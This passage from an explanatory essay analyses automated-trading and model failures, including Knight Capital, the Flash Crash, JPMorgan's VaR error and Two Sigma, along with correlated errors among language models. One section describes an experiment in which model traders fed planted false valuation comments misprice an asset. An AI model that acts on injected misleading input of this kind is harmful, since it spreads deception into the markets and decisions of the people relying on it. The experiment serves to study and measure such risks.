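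The exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, and Knight had to trade out of the remaining positions. The next day, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that it had done so at a loss of about $440 million. The firm's third-quarter results, *Knight Capital reports $389.9 million loss on technology glitch*, raised the figure to $461.1 million, including related costs. A group of investors led by Jefferies rescued the firm with $400 million in return for most of the company. In July 2013 Knight merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

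### The checks that failed to stop it

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, when orders for the early trading session caused an internal system at Knight to start e-mailing staff. The system sent 97 e-mails, which referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed this type of message as an alert, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on the e-mails before the opening or used them to diagnose the problem afterwards.

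Most of Knight's controls against mistaken orders examined orders before they reached the router. The 212 orders would have passed any such check because they contained no errors. The mistake arose inside the router, and no control compared the orders that came out with the orders that had gone in. Such a comparison could have revealed that the router was buying far more shares than customers had asked for, even without any information about Power Peg.

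One control did apply to child orders, and it stopped the router from trading at prices more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market when the parent order arrived. But it exempted orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, including all 212 parent orders.

The unwanted shares went into an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. At the morning's average growth rate of about $2.5 million a second, the positions would have passed the limit almost at once. Even if an automatic stop had taken a full minute to work, the loss might have been nearer $10 million than $460 million. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that stopped some strategies when losses passed a limit.

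Senior staff saw the positions building up at the opening through PMON, a monitoring tool that showed trades only after they had happened and could not block new ones. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so staff had to know each account's limit to see that Knight had exceeded it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and produced inaccurate reports that morning. The account held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from. Exchange officials also noticed the unusual trading and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

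The technology staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This brought Power Peg back on those servers while flagged orders were still arriving, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. The SEC did not publish when the staff removed the code or estimate how much of the loss the removal caused.

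Removing the new code was a natural response, because the trouble had begun on the first day of a new program and engineers often handle such trouble by going back to the last version that worked. But the old version had worked only because no orders carried the flag. To go back safely, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders too. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute while the router stayed connected to the market. It could have disconnected the router and looked for the cause afterwards, but it had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

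Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million through an automated system less than a year before. In October 2011 it used test data for a weekend rehearsal of its disaster recovery plans, and when trading began on Monday, one of its desks was still using that data to generate automatic price quotes. Knight limited the quoting system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to the disaster recovery checklist. These repairs were sensible, but Knight did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders to the market. The SEC criticised it for trying only to prevent "the exact problem at hand from recurring".

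### How the latent fault became active

The disabled counter was a latent fault for seven years. Knight's normal trading during those years was no evidence that Power Peg worked, because none of that trading used it. Faults in code in regular use tend to show up in the results, but a fault in unused code can stay hidden until the code runs.

Four conditions turned the fault into a loss. Power Peg was still on a server (P), its counter no longer worked (C), the new orders carried its old flag (F), and the server had missed the update (S). In the notation of the forest fire example:

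loss = P and C and F and S

Each condition was necessary under the "but for" test. The table shows what would probably have happened if Knight had acted differently at each point.

| Change | Probable result on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Knight deletes Power Peg in 2003 | The flag has no old program to start |
| Knight retests Power Peg in 2005 and repairs the counter | Power Peg starts, but stops when each order is complete |
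| Knight gives the new code a new flag in 2012 | Power Peg stays inactive on the eighth server |
| The technician updates all eight servers | The new code fills all the orders |

The earlier decisions did no harm when Knight made them. Leaving Power Peg in place in 2003 was safe while its counter worked, and moving the counter caused no trouble as long as nothing started Power Peg. Reusing the flag would also have been safe if the update had reached every server. But the reuse made a partial update more dangerous than no update, because servers that still had Power Peg were harmless until they received flagged orders. Once those orders began, any of these servers could start trading without limit.

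The people who made the later changes also needed to know about the earlier ones. Whoever reused the flag in 2012 may have known that it once started Power Peg, since the plan was to delete Power Peg. But Knight had not discovered that the counter was broken. Anyone who assumed Power Peg still worked would have expected a server that missed the update to fill some orders by an outdated method, a much smaller risk than the one Knight was taking.

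### Amplification, origination or both

The SEC treated the incident as a case of amplification, in which software greatly enlarged the effects of ordinary human mistakes. It warned in its order that the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". It also argued that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and averted the incident. In a press release on the same day, the SEC (2013) blamed two "critical technology missteps" by Knight: moving the counter in 2005 and the faulty installation in 2012.

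The software, however, did not repeat either mistake. The technician had overlooked a server once, whereas the router kept buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. If asked, the technician and everyone else at Knight would surely have said that the router should not keep buying after an order was complete. In this respect the trades resemble the income that the language model invented for the blurred pay slip.

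Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, describe the incident as the unexpected triggering of dormant code. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their managers do, often without any human error. A system is prone to such accidents when its parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and when they are so tightly connected that people have little time to intervene. Knight's router had both features. A change made for one application disabled a safeguard in another, and the resulting orders reached the market far faster than anyone could examine them.

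Perrow's theory gives some support to the view that the error originated in the system, but it doesn't imply that Knight was powerless to prevent it. Min and Borch also discuss research on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and recommend that trading firms adopt similar practices, partly to avoid collapses like Knight's.

The two counterfactual questions help classify the failure, though the answer to the first depends on which human input the investigator examines. The 212 customer orders were correct, and the failure happened anyway, but a correct installation would have prevented it.

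For the process question, the older process could be either eight clerks filling the orders by telephone or Power Peg as Knight last used it. If one clerk never received the firm's new instructions, that clerk would fill some orders in the old way but stop when each was complete. Power Peg would also have stopped, because its counter still worked then. Neither version of the older process would therefore have made the same wrong decision.

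| Human input | Failure even with the right input? | Same wrong decision, on a smaller scale, under the older process? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' orders, August 2012 | Yes | No | Origination |
| Installation on the servers, July 2012 | No | No | Joint failure |
| Test data left in use, October 2011 | No | Yes | Amplification |

The August loss is best described as a joint failure. The pipeline depended on human work, including installing the code, so it would be odd to count only the customers' orders as input. "Origination" still fairly describes the trading decisions themselves, since the software produced them and nobody intended them.

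The loss of October 2011 is a much clearer case of amplification. A human dealer who picked up the practice price list by mistake on Monday would also have quoted wrong prices, but fewer of them, and would probably have noticed sooner.

Because the overlooked instruction would have done little or no harm among the clerks, the gain for August 2012 has no useful value. We could produce a number by imagining a clerk who loses count and keeps buying, but that is a different mistake from missing a server, and nobody at Knight made it. At one trade every ten seconds, this clerk would make 270 trades in 45 minutes. The router made 4 million, or about 15,000 times as many. The SEC was right that speed accounts for the size of the loss, but speed doesn't explain why the router was making these trades. If the router had traded at the clerk's pace, the staff would have had time to find the fault before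 the firm lost much money.

### The objection from hindsight

The engineer John Allspaw objected to this style of reasoning in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argued that the SEC had listed the rules Knight broke, as a regulator should, but had not explained the accident. Statements about what people "could have" or "should have" done describe events that never took place and rely on knowledge those people did not have. To learn from an accident, an investigator needs to find out why the actions of the people involved made sense to them at the time.

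The SEC did not explain why the technician was confident that all the servers had the new code, or which signs led the staff to remove it. It also did not establish whether the staff had often received similar e-mails before. The 97 e-mails that Knight ignored were a much clearer warning if such messages had never arrived before than if hundreds arrived in an ordinary week.

Allspaw's argument is a good reason to be careful about blame, but it weakens the classification less, because the counterfactual questions are about what the loss depended on, not whether anyone should have foreseen it. A correct installation would have prevented the loss even if the technician had good reason to think the installation was already correct.

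The SEC's claim about the double-check depends more on hindsight. A second technician might have found the server the first one missed, but might also have trusted the same misleading sign. Allspaw points out that reviews and tests don't guarantee safety, and that many engineers could not list every piece of inactive code in their own systems.

The missing control on the router's output is harder to excuse in this way. A commenter on Allspaw's post noted that in 2010, well before the accident, the SEC had required controls at the point where orders enter the market. Allspaw replied that the rule left firms to decide which controls were "appropriate", and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers. That is true of the exact limits, but it is a less persuasive defence of a router that could exceed an account's limit by a factor of more than 3,000 without stopping.

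### The market access rule

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) set out Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The rule required firms that trade directly on an exchange to establish, document and maintain controls on the risks of doing so. Firms had to comply with the first parts of the rule from July 2011 and the rest from that November.

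The controls must be "reasonably designed" to block orders that would take a firm past a preset financial limit, as well as mistaken orders, including those with the wrong price or size and apparent duplicates. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The rule applies whatever the cause of a bad order, so a firm can comply without predicting which piece of old code will fail.

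The SEC charged the company, Knight Capital Americas LLC, but no individuals, in its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The main charges were that Knight had no adequate control between its router and the market, and no automatic link between its financial limits and its trading. The SEC also faulted the firm's procedures for installing code and responding to incidents.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so every control could have passed without covering that case. The written description of the controls was also incomplete, and staff attempting later reviews had to correct it first.

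In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The rule required a statement that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that the chief executive believed the certificate said what was required, but still counted it as a violation. It called Knight's violations wilful, which in American securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

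Knight faced two further charges under Regulation SHO, which governs short selling. Many of Power Peg's orders sold shares that Knight did not own. The regulation requires a seller to label such orders as short sales and arrange to borrow the shares, but Knight had done neither because nobody had planned the sales.

The SEC censured Knight, ordered it not to commit further violations, and imposed a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what the firm had lost. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, controlled its routers, linked financial limits to trading, and responded to incidents. If Knight found a recommendation too burdensome, it could propose an alternative, but the consultant had the final say. The consultant then had to certify that Knight had made the changes and, within another 180 days, review how they were working.

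The SEC had not issued formal guidance on Rule 15c3-5, so other brokers had to learn from the Knight case what the SEC expected of them, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. WilmerHale also noted that some of the charges, such as the failure to retest unused code, resembled a regulation on the reliability of market technology that the SEC had proposed but did not adopt until 2014. European rules that took effect in 2018 require algorithmic trading firms to test and monitor their systems and to prevent mistaken orders, though Min and Borch found that firms have considerable freedom to decide how. The firms they interviewed typically had "kill switches" that cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

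Regulators still use the market access rule against hidden coding faults. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a broker that had a check to pause unusually large customer orders. The check did not apply to orders that stayed inside the firm, and a coding error had labelled one trading strategy as internal although it sent orders to public exchanges. As a result, the check missed an order on 11 January 2023 to sell 140,000 shares, almost four times the stock's average daily trading volume. The price fell from 13 cents to 0.02 cents in under a minute, and Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. The shares in the order had been worth about $18,000 before the fall, and the broker agreed to pay a $70,000 fine.

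## Losses from programs that each did what they were built to do

Knight's router contained a broken counter, which a test could have found. Programs that all work as their owners intended can also cause harm when they react to one another. The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly.

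That September, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

### A program that sold a share of the volume

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The joint report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Worries about European government debt had unsettled the market all day, and standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

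The company used a program that targeted sales equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. For an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual dealing with programs that also took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes this time.

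Tying sales to volume is sensible as long as a busy market has many willing buyers. On 6 May much of the activity came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much for long. They bought some of the first contracts the company sold, then began selling to reduce their holdings. Few long-term investors were buying, so these firms increasingly traded with one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the market's volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

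Suppose the program sells 100 contracts to one fast firm, which sells them to a second, which sells them to a third, which sells them to a pension fund. Long-term investors have taken on only 100 contracts, but the recorded volume is 400. Under the 9% rule, the program then sells another 36 contracts instead of 9.

The effect builds from minute to minute. The table assumes that everyone else trades a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands once, five times or twelve times within the minute.

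| Minute | Program's sales if each contract trades once | Five times | Twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 2 | 981 | 1,305 | 1,872 |
| 3 | 988 | 1,487 | 2,922 |
| 4 | 989 | 1,569 | 4,056 |
| 5 | 989 | 1,606 | 5,280 |
| Eventually | 989 | 1,636 | No limit |

If each contract trades *m* times, every sale by the program leads to 0.09 × *m* further sales in the next minute. When that number is below 1, the program's sales settle at

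900 ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*) contracts a minute.

When *m* is above about 11, the program sells more each minute than it did the minute before, until the order runs out or something interrupts it. The real market was less regular. But the 27,000 contracts that fast firms traded in those 14 seconds would by themselves have raised the program's target for the next minute by about 2,400 contracts, although the firms bought only about 200 more contracts than they sold. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the report, the economist Donald Marron called this process positive feedback.

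### A pause that may have helped and pauses that did harm

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, explain that the safeguard acts when a run of orders would otherwise move the price too far. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but not trade. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning. The price stopped falling and soon began to rise.

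The exchange's owner, CME Group, told Congress that month that the pause had helped, noting that share prices kept falling in the stock market, which had no such safeguard. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, are less sure. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the market later and later, and the recovery also coincided with a change in the data feed, which began to mark them as late. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and allow that the pause may also have been necessary.

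The selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, so it was selling more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. Its selling therefore cannot explain the crash without the shortage of buyers.

In the stock market, many trading firms had automatic pauses that stopped their systems when prices moved beyond a set range. Each pause was reasonable because it gave staff time to check whether strange prices came from bad data. But so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers. Customers' orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back near $40 a minute later. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators soon introduced pauses that stopped all trading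 in a share at once.

### Disputes over the cause

The mutual fund company's choice of program is the human decision most open to criticism. An order with a lowest acceptable price would have stopped selling as the market fell. But the company wanted an ordinary hedge, and the program followed its instructions. If the company would have told a human dealer to sell at any price, its mistake was in how it chose to sell, and the program made the sale about 15 times as fast as the earlier one. However, a dealer would probably have slowed down or telephoned the client when the price collapsed, in which case the crash was a joint failure of the company and the automation.

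Even so, the company's program accounted for less than half of the more than 80,000 contracts that investors reducing their holdings sold, on balance, between 2:32 and 2:45. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues provide the best evidence for origination. They examined trading by more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before, and identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders. These traders' buying and selling was related to price movements in the same way during the crash as on the earlier days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. An earlier version of the study, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), had concluded that the fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. Both conclusions can be true, because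 trading that is harmless on a calm day can do damage when buyers are scarce. In engineers' terms, the market failed although no single program contained an obvious fault.

Another explanation emphasises the loss of trades that normally keep the price of index futures in line with the price of the shares. In these trades, firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2018) offers what it calls suggestive evidence that this link broke down. A large seller in the futures market could then reach only the buyers in that market. This also points towards origination, since the firms that stopped making these trades had not made a mistake that software could repeat.

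The prosecution of Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, suggested a more deliberate human cause. In April 2015 the CFTC accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel (CFTC, 2015). Sarao had adapted a trading program to display four to six very large sell orders and keep moving them so that they stayed a few steps from the best price, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade against them. On the day of the crash the orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders on display, according to the court order that Hedgeweek describes. The program changed them more than 81,000 times. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

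Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The same day, the CFTC (2016) announced a proposed civil settlement in which Sarao admitted its allegations, including manipulating the market on 6 May, and faced more than $38 million in financial sanctions. In January 2020 a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, with no further prison time, because Sarao had helped the government identify other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

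The admissions are good evidence of what Sarao intended, but weaker evidence that his orders caused the crash, because he could not have known how thousands of other traders' programs responded to them. The British judge who heard the extradition case had doubted Sarao's alleged role in the crash, according to Fortune (2016). Aldrich and colleagues found that sell orders so far from the best price had little or no relationship to later prices, and judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. They could not rule out that some trading programs were designed to detect such orders.

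If those programs did respond to the false orders, the crash comes closer to amplification, though the programs amplified a deception rather than a mistake. A person shouting false offers on a trading floor could also have misled other dealers, but could not have revised those offers 81,000 times in a day.

### Errors that stop cancelling out

The firms' private pauses did harm because so many firms had set up similar ones. Programs that make similar judgments can be dangerous in the same way, even if they never react to one another.

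Suppose 25 lenders each employ a person to value the houses that secure their loans. Some valuers overestimate and others underestimate the value of similar houses, so the average valuation is more accurate than most of the individual ones. The lenders then replace their valuers with language models that are individually just as accurate. If the models tend to overvalue the same houses, the average is hardly more accurate than a single valuation.

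The size of this effect depends on three quantities. Let σ be the standard deviation of one lender's error, which measures its typical size, *N* the number of lenders, and ρ the correlation between any two lenders' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Assuming that the errors are equally large and equally correlated, and that none of the lenders is too high or too low on average,

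variance of the average error = σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ *N* + ρ].

The square root of this variance is the typical error of the average. The first term in the brackets shrinks as more lenders join, but the second doesn't depend on *N*, so adding lenders can't reduce the error below a fixed level.

| How 25 lenders value houses | Typical error of one lender | Correlation | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
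| People whose errors are unrelated | $20,000 | 0 | $4,000 |
| People with similar training | $20,000 | 0.2 | $9,600 |
| Models as accurate as people | $20,000 | 0.6 | $15,700 |
| Models more accurate than people | $15,000 | 0.8 | $13,500 |

In the third row the formula gives $20,000² × (0.4 ÷ 25 + 0.6), or about 246 million, whose square root is about $15,700. Even an unlimited number of such lenders would reduce this only to $15,500. In the last row, each lender's valuations are a quarter better than those of the people in the second row, but the average is about 40% worse. A lender that tested its own model would see the improvement but not the worse average.

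Even if one lender's model makes a mistake only as large as a person would have made, automation across the market has removed the disagreement that used to keep the average valuation close to the truth. The models' shared error in house prices originated in the software if no person had made it before. But if the models learned it from past valuations that were consistently too high, they may have spread an old human error to lenders that had previously avoided it.

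### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

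Chance is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably also agree more often than chance. But some pairs of models shared more errors than others. Models from the same company tended to share more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One of Google's models and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between them.

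Averages over pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that all of them got wrong, far more than a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The gap remained when the comparison included only one model from each company.

For numerical estimates, the correlation translates directly into a number of independent opinions. If *N* answers have correlation ρ, their average is worth

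*N* ÷ [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent answers.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. At that level, 30 answers provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family did not make clearly more similar errors than models from different families, so using several suppliers might not have helped much.

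Shared errors also matter when each decision affects a different person. A qualified applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually apply to another, but this helps less if both employers' systems make the same errors. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their own system ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom any careful employer would reject, so the figure does not measure unfair exclusion. Kim and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which shared screening benefits applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more to choose from.

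### Experiments with language models as traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared behaviour could destabilise a market. They first gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and coming from the same company made no significant difference.

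Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random. As language models replaced them, the price followed the true value more closely, because the models had access to that value and traded towards it. Agreement among the models helped here because it was on the correct value.

In another version, every model also received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times the baseline. Orders from one of the three models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

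The test was severe because the advice was unanimous and false in every round, and each condition was run only three times. The random traders ignored the comments, so they are a poor substitute for people, who might have believed the same false story. The error began with the people who wrote the comments and the models spread it, so this is closer to amplification than to origination. The experiment did not include a market of human traders, which would show how much the models amplified the error.

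In other experiments, models' trading behavior varied more. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language models settled at the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, with large differences between model families. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) put 14 leading models in a simulated market, where they produced price bubbles like those in experiments with human investors. During the bubbles, the models' written reasoning shifted from what the asset was worth to where its price was heading.

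Using more varied models would reduce shared errors, but it might not make a market stable. According to *Machine Spirits* (2026), earlier experiments suggested that language models would calm markets, but that result may reflect how little variety the experiments included. Research on human markets has found that traders with different strategies can create instability simply by responding to one another. The programs in the Flash Crash also differed in kind, and the selling program sped up because the fast traders' programs followed a different rule.

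## Errors in building and using models, and how banks check for them

The programs that valued houses for the 25 invented lenders are what bank regulators call models. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, and to estimate what a complicated security is worth and how much they could lose on a bad day. One model can affect thousands of decisions, so regulators want banks to check models before relying on them.

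For fifteen years the main American text on model risk was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into estimates. Model risk is the possibility of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused.

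### Wrong models and misused models

A model can be wrong because its developers chose an unsuitable theory, used poor data, simplified too much or made a coding error. A sound model can also do harm if a bank applies it to a product or a kind of customer it was not built for, or keeps using it after the market has changed. SR 11-7 treats these as the two main sources of model risk. Either can lead to amplification or origination, as some invented cases at a lender illustrate.

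| | A person made the misjudgment, and the model repeats it | No person made the misjudgment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | A developer believes that self-employed people rarely repay, and builds in a penalty for them | A fault in the code drops the second income of anyone with two jobs |
| Sound model, wrongly used | A manager decides that a model for car loans will also do for mortgages | Customers' habits change, and the model's predictions slowly get worse |

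Regulators distinguish faults in a model from faults in its use. A reviewer also needs to consider whether anyone held the mistaken view behind the error. Asking a manager why a car-loan model should suit mortgages may be enough to expose the misjudgment. But if customers' habits have changed and nobody at the lender has noticed, the reviewer can find this out only by comparing the model's predictions with what customers went on to do.

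### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The office started using a new model to measure its risk a few months before the losses became public. A task force of the bank's managers reported on the episode in January 2013, and a committee of directors agreed with the substance of the report, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

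The model calculated value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a set of investments could lose in a given time. If a trading desk has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 95% level, the bank expects it to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR does not estimate how large those losses could be. Banks often set limits on VaR, so a desk with a lower VaR can take larger positions.

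With the new model, the bank reported a VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. The old method gave $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

Part of the calculation measured how much hazard rates changed from one date to the next. A hazard rate is the rate at which a company is likely to default, which analysts can infer from market prices. The person who built the model meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates:

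intended change = (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

calculated change = (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every result was half what it should have been. The rates in this table are invented.

| Old rate | New rate | Intended change | Calculated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 2.2% | 2.1% | −4.7% | −2.3% |
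| 2.1% | 2.4% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

When every change is half its proper size, so is the standard deviation of the changes. Suppose a desk loses $10 million whenever hazard rates rise by 1% of their level, and the daily changes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 6%. In a normal distribution, 5% of outcomes are more than 1.645 standard deviations on the bad side of the average, so

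correct VaR = 1.645 × 6 × $10 million ≈ $99 million

VaR with the error = 1.645 × 3 × $10 million ≈ $49 million.

Under a VaR limit of $99 million, the faulty spreadsheet would let this desk double its position.

The task force thought that the real error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not tell by how much, or whether the error affected every investment. The reported VaR of $67 million was 52% of the figure under the old method, but the drop cannot be attributed to the error alone because the two models also differed in other ways. The model did not choose any trades. Traders built up the positions, and the low VaR weakened a limit that might have restrained them.

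The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data from one to the next by hand, according to the task force's report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The bank's model review group noticed that this process was prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it. Nobody checked whether the office had done so. The group also asked for only limited tests of the model against past results. Automating the spreadsheets would have prevented copying mistakes, but it would not have corrected the error in the formula and might have made that error harder to notice.

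The people closest to the model had little reason to doubt it. The modeller reported to a trader, who wrote in an e-mail on 23 January 2012, shortly before the approval, that the modeller should keep pressing the reviewers. When staff later found one error in the model, they treated it as a one-off. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned in SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, that users are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. If the formula had doubled the office's VaR instead of halving it, the traders would probably have found the mistake within days.

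The wrong division was a slip by the modeller, who would have given the right formula if asked. The answer to the input question is no, because a correct formula would have prevented the error. If the older process is the bank's previous model, which did not contain the slip, the answer to the process question is also no, and the understated VaR is a joint failure. If the older process is an analyst applying the same mistaken formula with a calculator, the case is amplification, because the analyst would have made the same error on fewer figures.

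The bank replaced the senior managers responsible for the losses and changed how it governed models. The directors' committee recommended more systematic reports to the board on significant model risk and model approvals.

### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

A bank can approve a sound model and still suffer if someone changes it afterwards. The investment firm Two Sigma uses models to predict securities prices and trade for its clients. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC claims, without admitting or denying them. The SEC alleged that employees had noticed weaknesses in the firm's investment models and that the firm took four years to deal with them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). The settlement also covered a whistleblower protection rule.

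The following September the SEC sued Jian Wu, who had developed models at the firm, for fraud, and prosecutors announced criminal charges on the same day. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 Wu secretly altered at least fourteen models so that they largely copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, and that he presented the forecasts as original and earned millions of dollars in bonuses. The changes led the firm to trade in amounts it had not intended and cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

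The harm came from counting the same forecast several times. Suppose a fund buys $10 million of a share for each model that predicts a rise. If one model predicts a rise and four others copy its forecast without the fund's knowledge, the fund buys $50 million of the share based on one forecast. If that forecast is wrong, the fund loses five times as much as it would have with the first model alone.

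If the allegations are true, this case is closer to amplification than to origination, although the software amplified a deception rather than a mistake. A human analyst could also have copied colleagues' forecasts and passed them off as new, but could not have applied them to so many trades. Testing the models before their first use would not have caught changes made later. Under SR 11-7, a bank should let only approved people change a model's code and should log every change, but the guidance did not apply to Two Sigma, which is not a bank. Routinely comparing the models' forecasts might also have shown that those of supposedly independent models were too similar.

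### Accurate labels and harsh verdicts

An investigator could trace the error in JPMorgan's spreadsheet to a wrong formula in one cell. An experiment on training data shows how a model can make wrong decisions even when its formulas, its data and the people who supplied them are accurate.

*Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2023) compared two ways of labelling the same material. One group described what they saw, such as whether a dog in a photograph looked aggressive. Another group read a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs in a block of flats, and judged whether the dog broke it. People who described the dogs reported features that would break the rule more often than people who applied the rule reported a violation, though the answers should match if the rule is just a matter of fact. The labels differed by about 20% for dogs and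 about 8% for pictures of clothes judged against a dress code.

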